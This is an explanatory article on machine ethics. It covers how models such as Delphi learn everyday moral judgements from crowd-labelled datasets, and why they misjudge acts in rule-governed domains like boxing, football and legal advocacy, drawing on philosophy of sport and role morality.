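# Extending machine ethics from everyday moral norms to domains with their own rules

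## Models that predict everyday moral judgements

Punching someone in the street is ordinarily wrong and usually a crime, but punching an opponent in a boxing match is ordinarily neither, because both boxers have agreed to fight under rules that a referee enforces. Most people take this into account without noticing. A model that has learned from people's moral judgements of everyday situations may fail to do so and condemn the boxer. It can also approve of actions that a domain's rules forbid. For example, picking up a ball is harmless in a park but an offence for most players in a football match.

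Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines judge or act by moral standards. Much of the work since 2020 has focused on everyday moral judgement, also called commonsense morality, which is what ordinary people say is right or wrong in familiar situations. Boxing and other sports, games and professions are rule-governed domains, meaning activities with their own recognised rules, roles and officials. The problem is how to get a model that has learned everyday moral judgement to judge correctly in these domains.

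### How such a model is built

To build these models, researchers collect short descriptions of acts, often just a phrase such as "returning a lost wallet" or "reading a flatmate's diary", and ask people to label each one as good, bad or somewhere in between. They then fine-tune a language model, a neural network already trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on the labelled descriptions, until its outputs match the labels. The researchers keep some labelled descriptions out of the training, and the model's score is the share of these for which its label matches the one people gave.

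"Accuracy" measures how often a model agrees with whoever labelled the data. Most researchers in the field are careful to say that this agreement does not make the verdicts right. The held-out items also come from the same dataset as the training items, so a model can score very well on them and still fail on kinds of description that the dataset does not include.

### Delphi

Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is a large-scale example of this approach. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Delphi*) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that they merged from five existing datasets. Two of these, Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, are discussed separately below. Moral Stories contains short stories in which a character pursues the same aim in a moral and an immoral way. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contributes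 online posts that people have rated for offensiveness, and Scruples contributes pairs of acts from Reddit anecdotes, ranked by which act is worse.

Many of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements are variants of the same entry. Jiang and colleagues turned each entry into several, such as the bare act, the same act as a question, and the act with its situation added. They also gave each rule of thumb a negated version with the opposite answer. Social Chemistry 101 contains 292,000 rules of thumb. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that this dataset supplies about 1.5 million of the Norm Bank's judgements.

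Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The team started from UNICORN, a version of T5-11B with extra training on questions about physical and social common sense, because moral verdicts often depend on plain facts. For example, judging that it is wrong to have a child touch a live socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. Training on the Norm Bank then took about 72 hours. Given a description, the finished model outputs a class (good, discretionary or bad, where "discretionary" means that the choice is up to the person) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". It can also output agreement or disagreement with a moral statement, or pick the better of two acts.

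The 2021 abstract reports an accuracy of 92.1% for Delphi and 52.3% for GPT-3, OpenAI's large general-purpose model of 2020. Many readers took away that gap of forty points, but the two figures come from different measurements. The 92.1% is the share of Delphi's phrases that human raters found plausible, on a sample from the Norm Bank. The 52.3% comes from an automatic two-class test of a GPT-3 that had seen no worked examples. The fuller results from Jiang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison:

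| Free-form judgements, Norm Bank validation set | Delphi | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 30 examples | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or not bad (automatic) | 94.5% | 52.3% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Good, discretionary or bad (automatic) | 80.4% | 41.7% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Phrase is plausible (human raters) | 92.1% | not reported | 83.9% | not applicable |

Delphi scores highest on every line, but human raters put it about eight points ahead of GPT-3 prompted with thirty examples. The top line matters most for sport and games, because a model judging a boxing punch has to decide only whether it is bad, not whether it is positively good. On the three-way task, most of Delphi's errors came from confusing good with discretionary, and these errors disappear when the two classes are merged.

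Jiang and colleagues also collected 2,160 deliberately difficult questions from outside the Norm Bank, using crowdworkers and the logs of an online demo. Human raters accepted 80.6% of the phrases Delphi gave as answers and 75.8% of GPT-3's, so Delphi's lead shrank to about five points on these questions.

An everyday moral judgement is usually defeasible, meaning it holds by default but further facts can overturn it. The more relevant tests here are therefore those in which Jiang and colleagues added conditions to simple acts. Delphi's verdict was that ignoring a phone call is rude, even one from your parents, but that ignoring a call from parents who abandoned you is okay. Killing a bear was fine if done to save your child, but not if done to please your child. The journal version tested this more systematically, with 259 situations of varying complexity. Whenever context moved the human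 verdict up or down, Delphi's output moved in the same direction. Agreement was 74.5% when the size of the shift was also counted. Delphi's accuracy on these items was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's.

That is an impressive result for a model that learned from labels alone, and it bears on the boxing problem because a boxing match is also added context. A few of the published examples come close to a domain with its own rules. The model described mixing bleach with ammonia as dangerous, but doing so to produce chloramine in a laboratory as "expected". It described wearing pyjamas to a party as rude, but wearing them to a pyjama party as "expected". In the 2021 version, however, the class label next to that last phrase still marked the act as bad, contradicting the text.

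Delphi did worse on sport. Jiang and colleagues' 2021 list of its failures includes "stealing a ball while playing basketball" and "stealing a base while playing baseball". Both are legal plays that coaches teach to children, but Delphi's output for each was "It's wrong", the same as for plain stealing. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to limited generalisation in "unfamiliar domains like sports". Two lines in a table about a 2021 model are thin evidence, but they are a direct observation of the failure, reported by people with no motive to exaggerate it.

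In the 2025 article, the team discusses other limits, including social bias and uneven handling of cultural differences. They tested whether Delphi would affirm rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 kinds of people. It failed to do so in 1.3% of cases, most often for the poor, the homeless and people from regions in conflict. Delphi labelled kissing on the cheek as a greeting normal in France and rude in Vietnam, as the team wanted, but it also labelled eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. The team attributes both faults to the data, whose labels come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They add that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority for anyone's daily decisions, and they test a variant that combines it with stated moral rules.

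The same article explains why researchers might build a moral model from examples instead of principles. It traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to find people's underlying moral principles by studying their judgements of many particular cases. General principles can conflict (it is wrong to lie, and it is wrong to hurt someone you love), and there is no agreed way to resolve the conflicts. A researcher who writes the principles down also writes down her own values. These are good reasons to use examples for everyday morality, but they have less force in a sport, where someone has already written the rules and appointed an official to resolve conflicts.

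### Which situations the data contain

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which makes up most of the Norm Bank, gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations from four sources: post titles from a Reddit forum for confessions (32,000), post titles from another where people ask whether they have behaved badly (30,000), sentences from a corpus of five-line stories (30,000), and titles from the archive of "Dear Abby", an American advice column (12,000). Crowdworkers then wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation. They were told to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old, and to make each rule understandable on its own. A typical rule is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Other workers labelled each rule by, for example, how many people would agree with it, how much social pressure there is to follow it and whether the act is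 legal.

Forbes and colleagues first illustrate a rule of thumb with the situation "Punching someone", to which they attach the rule that it is unacceptable to injure a person. They then turn to "Punching a friend who stole from me", which adds three more rules, about theft, betrayal and the wish for revenge. The data can therefore hold competing considerations about a single punch. But these considerations all come from everyday life, at the level of basic conduct taught to a five-year-old, and none of them covers boxing, where punching is allowed.

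The Norm Bank includes some situations involving sport and games. The topics that Jiang and colleagues print include playing chess online with a friend, a favourite team's hockey game and winning money at a casino. In one of the Moral Stories, a man named Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags after failing a test (labelled "It's fine"). In these examples, sport is something people go to or relax with. None covers what one player may do to another during a match.

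The ETHICS dataset is smaller and more carefully filtered. In *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, crowdworkers wrote pairs of first-person sentences in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other. The researchers took longer stories from Reddit, keeping only those where at least 100 users had voted on who was to blame and 95% of them agreed. They also discarded items that labellers disagreed on and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

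ETHICS has clear labels, which make it a clean test, but it contains comparatively few of the contested or unusual cases in which the default moral verdict fails. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example "I broke into a building", which counts as wrong even though a firefighter might break in to save someone. Readers are meant to assume that nothing unusual is going on, so the dataset reasonably rewards a model for giving the default verdict when no special circumstances are given. The part on duties comes closer to the rules of a profession. Workers named a role and then wrote responsibilities that do or do not follow from it. For example, a high-school teacher should give students feedback, but need not cook them dinner and should not let them cheat. These items test whether a model knows what a teacher's role involves, but any adult would recognise the rules in them without having read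 a code of conduct.

ETHICS was hard for models in 2020. The best one, a fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the normal test and 47.9% on a harder test that excluded items models could solve using superficial cues. On justice, duties and virtues, a model earned credit only if it got a whole group of near-identical sentences right. Commonsense morality was easier on the normal test, where RoBERTa-large scored 90.4%, but it scored only 63.4% on the harder version. A year later, Delphi reached 95.2% and 74.6% after further training on the task.

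Researchers disagree about whether everyday norms such as manners are part of morality. Running a blender at dawn is bad manners, but calling it immoral seems too strong. Jiang and colleagues include manners on purpose, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, excludes etiquette on the grounds that polite behaviour is not the same as right behaviour. The same difficulty arises in sport, where a player can break a courtesy without breaking a rule, and vice versa. A dataset that gives "rude" and "wrong" the same negative label does little to help a model distinguish them.

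### General-purpose models on the same data

Most people with a moral question for an AI today would ask a chatbot rather than train a special model. Chatbots are trained on a vast range of text and then on general instructions and feedback, with moral labels at most a small part of the mix. The 2025 Delphi article reports some early scores for such systems on the Norm Bank. Without worked examples, GPT-3 got 60.2%, GPT-3.5 79.4% and GPT-4, a 2023 model, 79.5%, while Delphi got 92.8%. The article concludes that scale and general alignment training are not enough and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching.

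Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) cast some doubt on that conclusion in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They tested four open models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo2 families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, first asking each to mark 2,024 moral claims from the Norm Bank as true or false. With no training beyond text prediction, the models did poorly. The smallest Llama was barely better than chance, and the largest got about 75% right. The chat versions of the Llama models scored roughly 8 points higher.

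The team then tried a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which uses no human verdicts. It starts with random labels on a handful of claims, then repeatedly labels further claims and revises old labels. It mostly keeps changes that make the whole set more coherent, meaning that the raw model can easily predict each label from all the others and that no two labels contradict each other. The resulting labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models. This was better than the chat versions and about as good as models fine-tuned on human labels.

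The gains were even larger on the commonsense part of ETHICS, where the smallest Llama went from 65% to 86% and the Mistral model from 67% to 96%. On the well-being part, the same two models reached only 60%. The natural interpretation, which Alizadeh and colleagues favour, is that a language model learns a good deal of everyday moral judgement from its original training text, and that the difficulty lies in eliciting it. But ETHICS has been on a public code site since 2020, so some of the effect may be due to the original training data having included some of the items and their answers.

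Delphi scored 98.0% on true-or-false claims from the Norm Bank in 2021, after training on nearly 400,000 items in the same format, so these results don't show that general models have caught up with it on such claims. The samples and wording differ, so the gap between 81% and 98% is only a rough guide. The four open models are also modest by 2026 standards, and their scores probably understate how well the leading systems would answer such questions.

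A better score on these datasets would, in any case, only show better performance on the same limited part of everyday life. Clausen and colleagues traced the sources of 45 datasets for testing the moral judgement of language models. The great majority go back to three: ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101, all built mainly from Reddit and crowdwork. These derived datasets include even MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that developers have long used to compare language models. Clausen and colleagues object that each new dataset inherits the gaps of the old ones while making them harder to see, and that Reddit over-represents young men in North America. Some of the 45 draw on other material, including film scripts, newspapers and the scenarios of text-based games.

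## How a domain's rules change the moral standing of an act

A boxer's punch differs morally from the same punch in the street because rules define the match, both boxers have agreed to enter it, each has a role in it, and a referee penalises breaches. Some moral limits still hold whatever the rules allow. These factors affect the moral judgment in different ways, and only some of them may apply to an act in another domain.

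### Rules that create acts

Some rules tell people how to do things they could do anyway. People would eat together without table manners, for example. Other rules create the activity they govern. Nobody could score a goal in football or castle in chess before those games had rules, even by making the same movements. The American philosopher John Searle made this distinction well known in the 1960s, calling the two sorts regulative and constitutive rules. In their introduction to Argumenta's *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (2018), Giuseppe Lorini and Wojciech Żełaniec trace the idea back to a lecture that the Polish legal scholar Czesław Znamierowski gave in Lwów in 1923.

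Searle's formula for a constitutive rule is "X counts as Y in context C". Sending a ball over a line (X) counts as scoring (Y) in a football match (C). The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that the formula distinguishes descriptions of acts, not kinds of rule. The same player both moves a ball and scores, and only the second description depends on the rules. The objection is useful for moral judgement because people judge an act under some description, and if that description omits the context (C), they may have only X to judge.

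Delphi's verdict that stealing a base is wrong was a mistake about what the act counts as in baseball. The word "stealing" is misleading, because the runner only advances without waiting for a team-mate's hit. Nobody loses any property, so there is no theft for the rules to excuse. Boxing is a harder case, because a punch that the rules count as a scoring blow is still a blow to someone's head and hurts as much as it would in the street. Giving the punch a new name can't be what makes it acceptable, because a gang could then make its beatings acceptable by writing rules for them.

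Even a complete set of constitutive rules does not determine what people are doing when they follow it. In 1969 the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer imagined a country, Ruritania, where each community has one chess set and a priest plays through a game once a year to learn the will of the gods. If white mates black, the crops will flourish, and if black mates white, there will be trouble. Every move obeys the rules of chess, yet nobody competes or wins. Lorini and Żełaniec conclude that ideas such as "game" and "victory" belong to the background of the rules rather than the rules themselves. That background also affects moral judgments. A chess player who loses on purpose cheats the spectators and perhaps the opponent. A Ruritanian priest who steers white to victory may have offended the gods, but he has no obvious opponent to cheat.

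### Suits on playing a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the starting point for most later philosophy of sport, Bernard Suits explained why people accept rules that make a task harder. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) describes the four elements he found in every game. First, players aim at a result that they could achieve without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Second, they limit themselves to certain means, which are always less efficient than others they could have used. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a boxer who wants an opponent on the floor for a count of ten may not use a baseball bat. Third, constitutive rules specify which means the players may use. Fourth, the players accept the rules just because doing so makes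 the game possible, an attitude Suits called lusory, from the Latin for play.

A domain's rules can make a harmless act an offence. Using one's hands is not wrong in itself, and football's ban on handling the ball protects nobody from injury. The ban makes the game harder, and both teams have accepted it, so an outfield player who picks up the ball escapes a difficulty that everyone else still faces. The objection to this rests on fairness, an ordinary moral idea, but an onlooker has to know the rules of football to see that picking up the ball is unfair.

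Suits's fourth element requires a player to accept the rules, not just follow them. Suppose a player has decided to break the rules whenever nobody will notice, but never gets the chance. She breaks no rules all afternoon, yet on Suits's account she has not been playing the game, because she never accepted its rules.

### Consent, roles, penalties and limits

In boxing, whether an act is wrong depends mostly on what the boxers have consented to. Warren Fraleigh, a philosopher of sport, argued that sports depend on an agreement among the players to follow the rules as well as on the rules themselves. This agreement is usually unspoken, but it is fairly specific. A boxer agrees to take punches from a gloved fist, above the belt, during a round. Kosiewicz (2014), in *Foul Play in Sport as a Phenomenon Inconsistent with the Rules*, describes two heavyweights who went beyond what their opponents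 had agreed to. Andrzej Gołota repeatedly hit an opponent below the belt, and Mike Tyson bit off a piece of Evander Holyfield's ear. Both lost by disqualification. Holyfield had agreed that Tyson might knock him unconscious, which is arguably worse than losing a piece of ear, but he had not agreed to be bitten. The fact that an act happens in a boxing match is therefore not enough to excuse it.

Agreement can cover deceit as well as force, as when players of the board game Diplomacy lie to their allies.

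Permissions also depend on a person's role. Boxers may hit each other but not the referee. A football goalkeeper may handle the ball inside her own penalty area, but her team-mates may not. Roles also carry duties, some of which override what the players want. A boxing referee has to stop a fight when one boxer can no longer defend himself, even if both boxers want to continue.

The purpose of penalties for breaking rules matters a great deal in the dispute over tactical fouls below. The philosopher Patrick Riordan described punishment in games as restorative. An offender has tried to gain an advantage by forbidden means, and the penalty restores the balance of fairness that the offence disturbed. On this view, a free kick undoes a wrong as far as possible, but does not make the foul permissible.

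Some moral limits apply to the rules themselves. English criminal law does not generally accept a victim's consent as a defence to causing real injury, but it makes an exception for properly conducted sport. Philosophers disagree about whether boxing deserves this exception. Nicholas Dixon argued in 2001 that the state should protect boxers' own autonomy by banning blows to the head and allowing only those between the waist and the neck. Nigel Warburton had defended the status quo in 1998, arguing that criminalising boxing would drive it underground, where it might do more harm. The rules of boxing permit punches to the head, so consulting them cannot settle whether the law should allow such punches. Judging an act to be "allowed inside" a domain therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that the domain is morally tolerable.

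### Four kinds of case

Comparing the everyday verdict with the domain's verdict gives four kinds of case that matter here.

| Kind of case | Example | Everyday verdict | Written rules | Usual view among players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outside but allowed inside | A boxer punches an opponent on the jaw | Wrong | Allowed | Acceptable |
| Harmless outside but forbidden inside | An outfield footballer picks up the ball during play | Harmless | Forbidden | Unacceptable |
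| Against the rules but accepted by many players | A defender pulls an attacker back by the shirt to stop a promising attack | Mildly wrong | Forbidden | Often acceptable |
| Wrong both inside and outside | A footballer stamps on an opponent's leg after the whistle | Wrong | Forbidden | Unacceptable |

The punch is the simplest case, because the rules allow it and the players consent to it. Handling the ball is more complicated than the table suggests, because "forbidden" covers more than one moral fault. A ball that strikes a careless defender's raised arm may bring a free kick, but few people would call the defender a bad person. Deliberate handballs also differ in whether they depend on deception. At the 1986 World Cup Diego Maradona punched the ball into England's goal, and the goal stood only because he concealed the handball from the referee. At the 2010 World Cup Luis Suárez of Uruguay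 stopped a certain Ghanaian goal with his hands in plain view. The referee sent him off and gave Ghana a penalty kick, but the handball still worked, because Ghana missed the penalty and Uruguay went on to win the match.

Suárez's handball was a tactical foul, also called a strategic or professional foul. The player breaks a rule openly and deliberately, expecting the penalty but judging that the gain will outweigh it. In *When a Foul is Not a Foul*, Black (2026) distinguishes tactical fouls from cheating, which depends on concealment. A tactical fouler's plan allows for punishment, so escaping it would only be a bonus, and feigning innocence to the referee does not by itself make the player a cheat. Black's example is the final of the 2020 European Championship, in which the Italian defender Giorgio Chiellini pulled England's Bukayo Saka back by the collar in the 96th minute and received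 a yellow card. Many spectators who were not supporting England admired the foul.

None of the first three factors applies to an injury inflicted after the whistle. The act is not a move in the game, the victim has not agreed to it, and no player's role includes it. An equally severe injury from a hard but legal tackle is different because the tackler was trying to win the ball and the opponent had accepted that risk.

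Three of these cases can be judged without much theory. The tactical foul is harder because the rules forbid it but players routinely commit it. Philosophers of sport have argued about it for decades, and their answers depend on what they think players are obliged to follow.

### Formalism: the written rules

Formalists hold that a sport consists of its written rules and that conduct within it is right or wrong according to whether it follows them. This view has several strengths. Both teams can read the rules before the match, a referee from another country can apply them, and nobody can excuse an offence by saying that everyone does it at home. Formalism also explains why a cheat's victory seems hollow. A runner who takes a bus for part of a marathon course has not won the marathon, because a marathon requires running the whole course.

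Strict formalists go further and claim that nobody can play a game while breaking its rules. On this view, Chiellini stopped playing football when he grabbed Saka's collar, and a tactical foul is wrong because it isn't part of the contest. The main objection is that this would end far too many games. A false start would end a sprint, and the first shot to land out would end a tennis match.

Formalists reply by separating the rules that define play from those that set penalties and restarts, which they call regulative, using the word more loosely than Searle does. A foul breaks a defining rule, the regulative rules provide the remedy, and the game continues. Graham McFee doubts that anyone can draw this line in practice. When one outfield player handles the ball to stop an attack, the regulative rules apply. But if all the players handled the ball all the time, they would no longer be playing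 football, so the ban on handling seems to be a defining rule as well.

The reply may save formalism, but it leaves formalists with less to tell a player who is deciding whether to foul. *Formalism and strategic fouls* (2017) accepts this, arguing that formalism can accommodate the tactical foul and is neutral about whether it is permissible. Suits similarly regarded rules whose breach carries a fixed penalty as extensions of the constitutive rules, and he thought breaking one could sometimes be the right tactic. So a player can learn from the rulebook that pulling a shirt is an offence and what penalty it carries, but not whether to do it.

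A sport may have several rulebooks, so a claim that an act is "against the rules of basketball" sometimes needs to specify whose rules. Abanazir (2024), in *Normative Pluralism and Sporting Integrity*, points out that basketball's international federation and the NBA, the main North American league, each make and enforce their own norms, and that boxing has four international federations.

### Conventionalism: the ethos

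Conventionalists start from the fact that people have to decide how a game's rules apply. Fred D'Agostino, who founded this approach in 1981, called the unofficial conventions that players and officials use to apply the rules in concrete circumstances the game's "ethos". Amateurs in a park often ignore the offside rule, and everyone there agrees that they are playing football. Referees apply basketball's rules on contact and travelling (moving with the ball without bouncing it) differently at different levels. The ethos also includes duties that aren't in the rules. Footballers put the ball out of play when someone needs medical attention, and both teams are likely to blame a player who carries on, although he has broken no written rule.

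An observer who knew only the rulebook would misjudge these cases. Conventionalism therefore plausibly describes sport as people actually play it, and it explains the tactical foul simply. D'Agostino distinguished between what is permissible under the rules and what is acceptable under the ethos, so a foul can be impermissible but acceptable. *Conventional fouls* (2020) builds on this distinction to argue that a type of tactical foul is justifiable in a given sport if a legitimate convention allows it. By this standard, fouling to stop the clock in basketball is justifiable because players recognise such a convention, but fouling to stop a counter-attack in football is less clearly justifiable because people still contest it.

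But conventions can be vile. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples are a team's convention of never passing to a black player and a convention of spitting at opponents. Widespread practice would not make either of them right, so the existence of a convention can't be enough to justify what it allows. *Conventional fouls* guards against this with the word "legitimate", but whether a convention justifies an act then depends on what makes the convention legitimate.

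William Morgan, the best-known recent conventionalist, replies by distinguishing surface conventions from deep ones. Surface conventions solve practical problems, such as how to restart after an injury. Deep conventions express what a community thinks its sport is for, and people can appeal to them to criticise a surface convention. Amateurs who play for love of the game have reason to reject the tactical foul, whereas professionals who play to win for a living have reason to accept it.

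The history of football fits this rather well. Corinthian, an English amateur club, would never foul intentionally, and its goalkeeper stepped aside when the other side had a penalty, according to an article by the legal philosopher George Letsas in Freethought Blogs' *Intentional fouling in sports* (2021). When the penalty kick was new in 1891, one critic called it "a standing insult to sportsmen" to play under a rule based on the assumption that they would trip and push on purpose. It would be odd to fault either the Corinthians or today's professionals for playing the other's game badly. Critics of Morgan ask, though, what anyone could appeal to if a deep convention were itself objectionable. His reply seems to leave the same problem at a deeper level.

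*Formalism Conventionalized* combines the two accounts by adding David Lewis's theory of coordinating conventions to Suits's definition of a game. These conventions are shared solutions to problems that people can solve only by acting alike. They determine which rules a group plays by, and can adapt those rules. On this view, amateurs who ignore offside aren't breaking a rule of their game, because their game has no offside rule.

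### Broad internalism: the point of the sport

The standard argument for going beyond both rules and conventions uses a baseball game from 1887. Reddy Mack, a Louisville player, had just scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, who was trying to put out the next Louisville runner. The rules at the time prohibited only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a base runner once he had scored. Under a literal reading, his interference was legal and the next run would have counted, but the umpire called the next runner out. John Russell, who revived the story in 1999, remarks that the opposite ruling would have invited a nine-inning wrestling match. Baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and the umpire interpreted the rules to protect that test. The league later changed the rule to match his ruling.

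Broad internalists, or interpretivists, conclude from such cases that a sport contains principles as well as rules and conventions, and that the right reading of its rules is the one that makes best sense of the sport as a whole. They take this idea from Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should interpret the law in the light of principles such as justice. For Robert Simon, a leading defender of the view, the central principle is that competition is a mutually acceptable quest for excellence. Rules and conventions are then open to criticism, including the vile conventions above. For example, a team that never passes to a black player is wasting excellence as well as acting unjustly.

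However, writers who apply the same principle to the tactical foul have reached opposite conclusions. Fraleigh argues that a sport exists to test certain skills and that deliberate fouls get around the test. Simon argues that the best test sometimes includes them. He describes two basketball teams, A and B, that have each won one close game against the other. In the deciding game, A leads by two points and has the ball with nine seconds left. If B does nothing, A can hold the ball until time runs out. If B fouls, A gets two free throws worth a point each, and B is likely to get the ball back with a chance of a three-point shot. If A makes both free throws, it leads by four points, which B can't make up with one shot. A three-point shot would tie the game if A missed one free throw and win it for B if A missed both.

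Simon gives three reasons why this foul can be morally appropriate. The teams are equal in the skills that define basketball (constitutive skills), so it is fair to compare them on the skills used after a foul, such as free-throw shooting (restorative skills). The foul makes the end of the game a harder test than it would be if A just kept the ball. And the rules create the incentive to foul, which suggests that free throws may be something a team accepts in exchange for a strategic choice rather than a punishment.

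Imbrišević disputes each of these reasons in *Robert Simon and the Morality of Strategic Fouling*. If equal teams may move on to restorative skills, teams that are equal in those too could presumably move on to another kind of foul, and so on without end. A team that keeps the ball is still testing its opponents, who are free to try to win it. Most importantly, both sides agreed to one contest, and B has no authority to replace it with another. A penalty shoot-out in football also changes the test to a restorative skill, but the rules provide for that change.

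The argument from agreement is the most persuasive of the three, but it depends on what the players agreed to. If everyone enters a professional game expecting late fouls, B has arguably changed nothing. Oliver Leaman argued in 1981 that even cheating stops being unfair once all competitors recognise it as an option. Imbrišević replies that a common practice does not give players the authority to change the test. He adds that teams that refuse to foul are at a disadvantage, so going along with the practice is weak evidence that a team endorses it.

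Much of the dispute is about whether a penalty is a price or a punishment. Russell compares the tactical foul to paying a toll to cross a bridge. Letsas compares it to crime, because the law does not treat theft as a choice to be made by weighing costs and benefits. Imbrišević (2020) argues in *Paying to Break the Rules* that even full compensation is the wrong idea, since it comes from a part of the law that deals with making good a loss. He observes in an earlier article that the fouling side is often better off after "compensating" its victim. Officials can reduce this advantage. In 2016 the NBA changed its rules on some deliberate fouls so that the fouled team keeps the ball, which removes most of the benefit of fouling.

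Morgan's main objection to broad internalism is that its principles are too vague to guide decisions, and the disagreement between Fraleigh and Simon supports him. An interpretivist can reply that judges also disagree about principles without giving them up, and that "protect the test of skill" did settle Mack's case. The principle also sets limits on fouling that both sides could accept. Simon defends only "judicious" fouls in close games, and anyone would consider a match that consisted mostly of free throws a poor test of basketball. But reasonable people can still disagree about whether the principle allows a single late foul, and the arguments don't support a confident verdict either way.

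### Whether sport is exempt from ordinary morality

All three accounts assume that players can act wrongly. Kosiewicz denies that sport itself supplies any moral standard. He argues that the regulations define each sport completely and are purely practical instructions for running a contest. He considers morality external to sport, whose premises lie "beyond moral good and evil". Part of his support is that moral codes disagree, which he thinks leaves no common standard to impose on athletes from different cultures.

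A more popular version is called "bracketed morality". Hanson and Savage, in *What Role Does Ethics Play in Sports?*, illustrate it with an American football player who is vicious on the field and gentle at home. On this view, the game is a separate world, so his viciousness there isn't wrong. Hanson and Savage reject the idea, arguing that sport requires fairness, integrity, responsibility and respect. Psychologists have also studied whether athletes judge this way.

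A boxer need not feel guilty about a clean knockout, as the exemption claim implies, but consent and the rules already explain why, without any general suspension of morality. If sport were exempt from morality, nobody could object on moral grounds to a sport whose rules required a fight to the death, and the argument over whether to ban head punches would make no sense. Kosiewicz defends the exemption by appealing to moral disagreement, but people disagree about morality outside sport as well, and few conclude that business or family life is exempt.

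Russell defends a milder view, which Black sets out at length. He argues that because play is partly disengaged from everyday life, it has room for "competitive shenanigans", conduct that is morally doubtful but tolerable, such as tactical fouls. He compares this conduct with humour, where a joke can be a little cruel and still be worth having. The cruelty still counts against the joke, so Russell is arguing for tolerating such conduct, not for exempting it from moral judgment. Black adds that this tolerance has a limit, because a tactical foul works only while most players obey the rules most of the time. If everyone fouled constantly, there would be no contest in which to gain an advantage.

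### Role morality

Professions raise the same problem with higher stakes and less consent from the people affected. Suppose a man tells his defence lawyer in confidence that he committed the robbery for which he is on trial. A friend who heard this might urge him to confess, and might go to the police if he refused. His lawyer must normally keep the secret. She may still make the prosecution prove its case, question the reliability of a witness she believes to be truthful, and argue that the evidence falls short, but she may not invent evidence or call a witness to say what she knows to be false. Professional codes set out such duties in detail, and researchers also use these codes as standards for testing models.

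The explanation for boxing does not apply here, because Holyfield agreed to fight Tyson but the robbery victim did not agree to have a lawyer cast doubt on her honesty. Any justification has to come from what the lawyer's role achieves. The usual justification is that the state is far more powerful than the person it accuses, and that a trial protects the innocent only if every defendant, including the guilty, has someone who will test the case against him. A lawyer who helped only the clients she believed innocent would be deciding guilt in private, before the court had heard the evidence.

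Charles Fried offered a more personal defence in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). He argued that a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose, and so may put a client's interests ahead of a stranger's, as any friend may. The analogy is strained, because friends don't normally charge for their help, and friendship wouldn't excuse making a truthful stranger look like a liar. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum attacked the reliance on roles more generally. He argued that deception is still deception when a profession gives it another name. Likewise, a boxer's punch is still a punch, so it needs a justification beyond the rules of boxing.

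A role can justify an act only if the institution is defensible and the permission serves the institution's purpose. Social recognition is not enough. Slave-catchers had a recognised role, backed by laws and officials, but it did not justify what they did. Searle held that institutions create real obligations. For example, once a community accepts that certain words count as a promise, whoever says them is bound. But William Butchard and Robert D'Amico, writing in Argumenta, note that Searle did not claim to have settled the moral question directly.

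Most of what defence lawyers do passes that test, since the right to a defence would mean little without confidentiality and the freedom to challenge evidence. Humiliating a truthful witness over matters with little bearing on the charge is harder to justify. Many legislatures have acted on that difference by restricting questions about a complainant's sexual history in rape trials, while leaving the defence free to test the rest of her evidence.

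## Why models trained on everyday judgements misjudge such acts

Delphi labelled stealing a base as wrong even though the description included the words "while playing baseball", so a missing domain can't explain the error. Delphi may have given the word "baseball" too little weight, its training may have taught it too little about the game, or the word "stealing" may have outweighed everything else. Each fault needs a different remedy, but we can't tell from the verdict "It's wrong" which one caused the error.

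### Four steps to a correct verdict

To judge an act correctly in a domain with its own rules, a model has to recognise the domain, recall its rule about the act, let that rule override the everyday verdict, and stop applying it outside the domain. A language model need not perform these steps in order, or even separately, but they are useful for sorting its errors.

| Step | An error at this step | Verdict the model gives |
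|---|---|---|
| Notice the domain | The description reads "I caught him with a left hook just before the bell", and the model treats it as a street fight | Wrong |
| Know the rule | The model recognises a boxing match but treats a legal punch to the ribs as a foul | Wrong |
| Let the rule override the default | The model answers correctly that boxers may punch each other on the jaw, then labels such a punch wrong | Wrong |
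| Stop where the domain ends | The model accepts a punch at a press conference because both men are boxers | Acceptable |

Researchers need follow-up questions to tell whether a model that misjudges a punch failed to recognise the activity, didn't know its rule, or didn't apply the rule. If the model correctly names the activity and states its rule but still condemns the punch, it has failed to treat the rule as overriding the everyday norm against hitting people.

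The same faults produce the opposite mistake when an act is harmless in everyday life but forbidden in a particular domain. A model that fails to account for the football match will approve of a midfielder picking up the ball.

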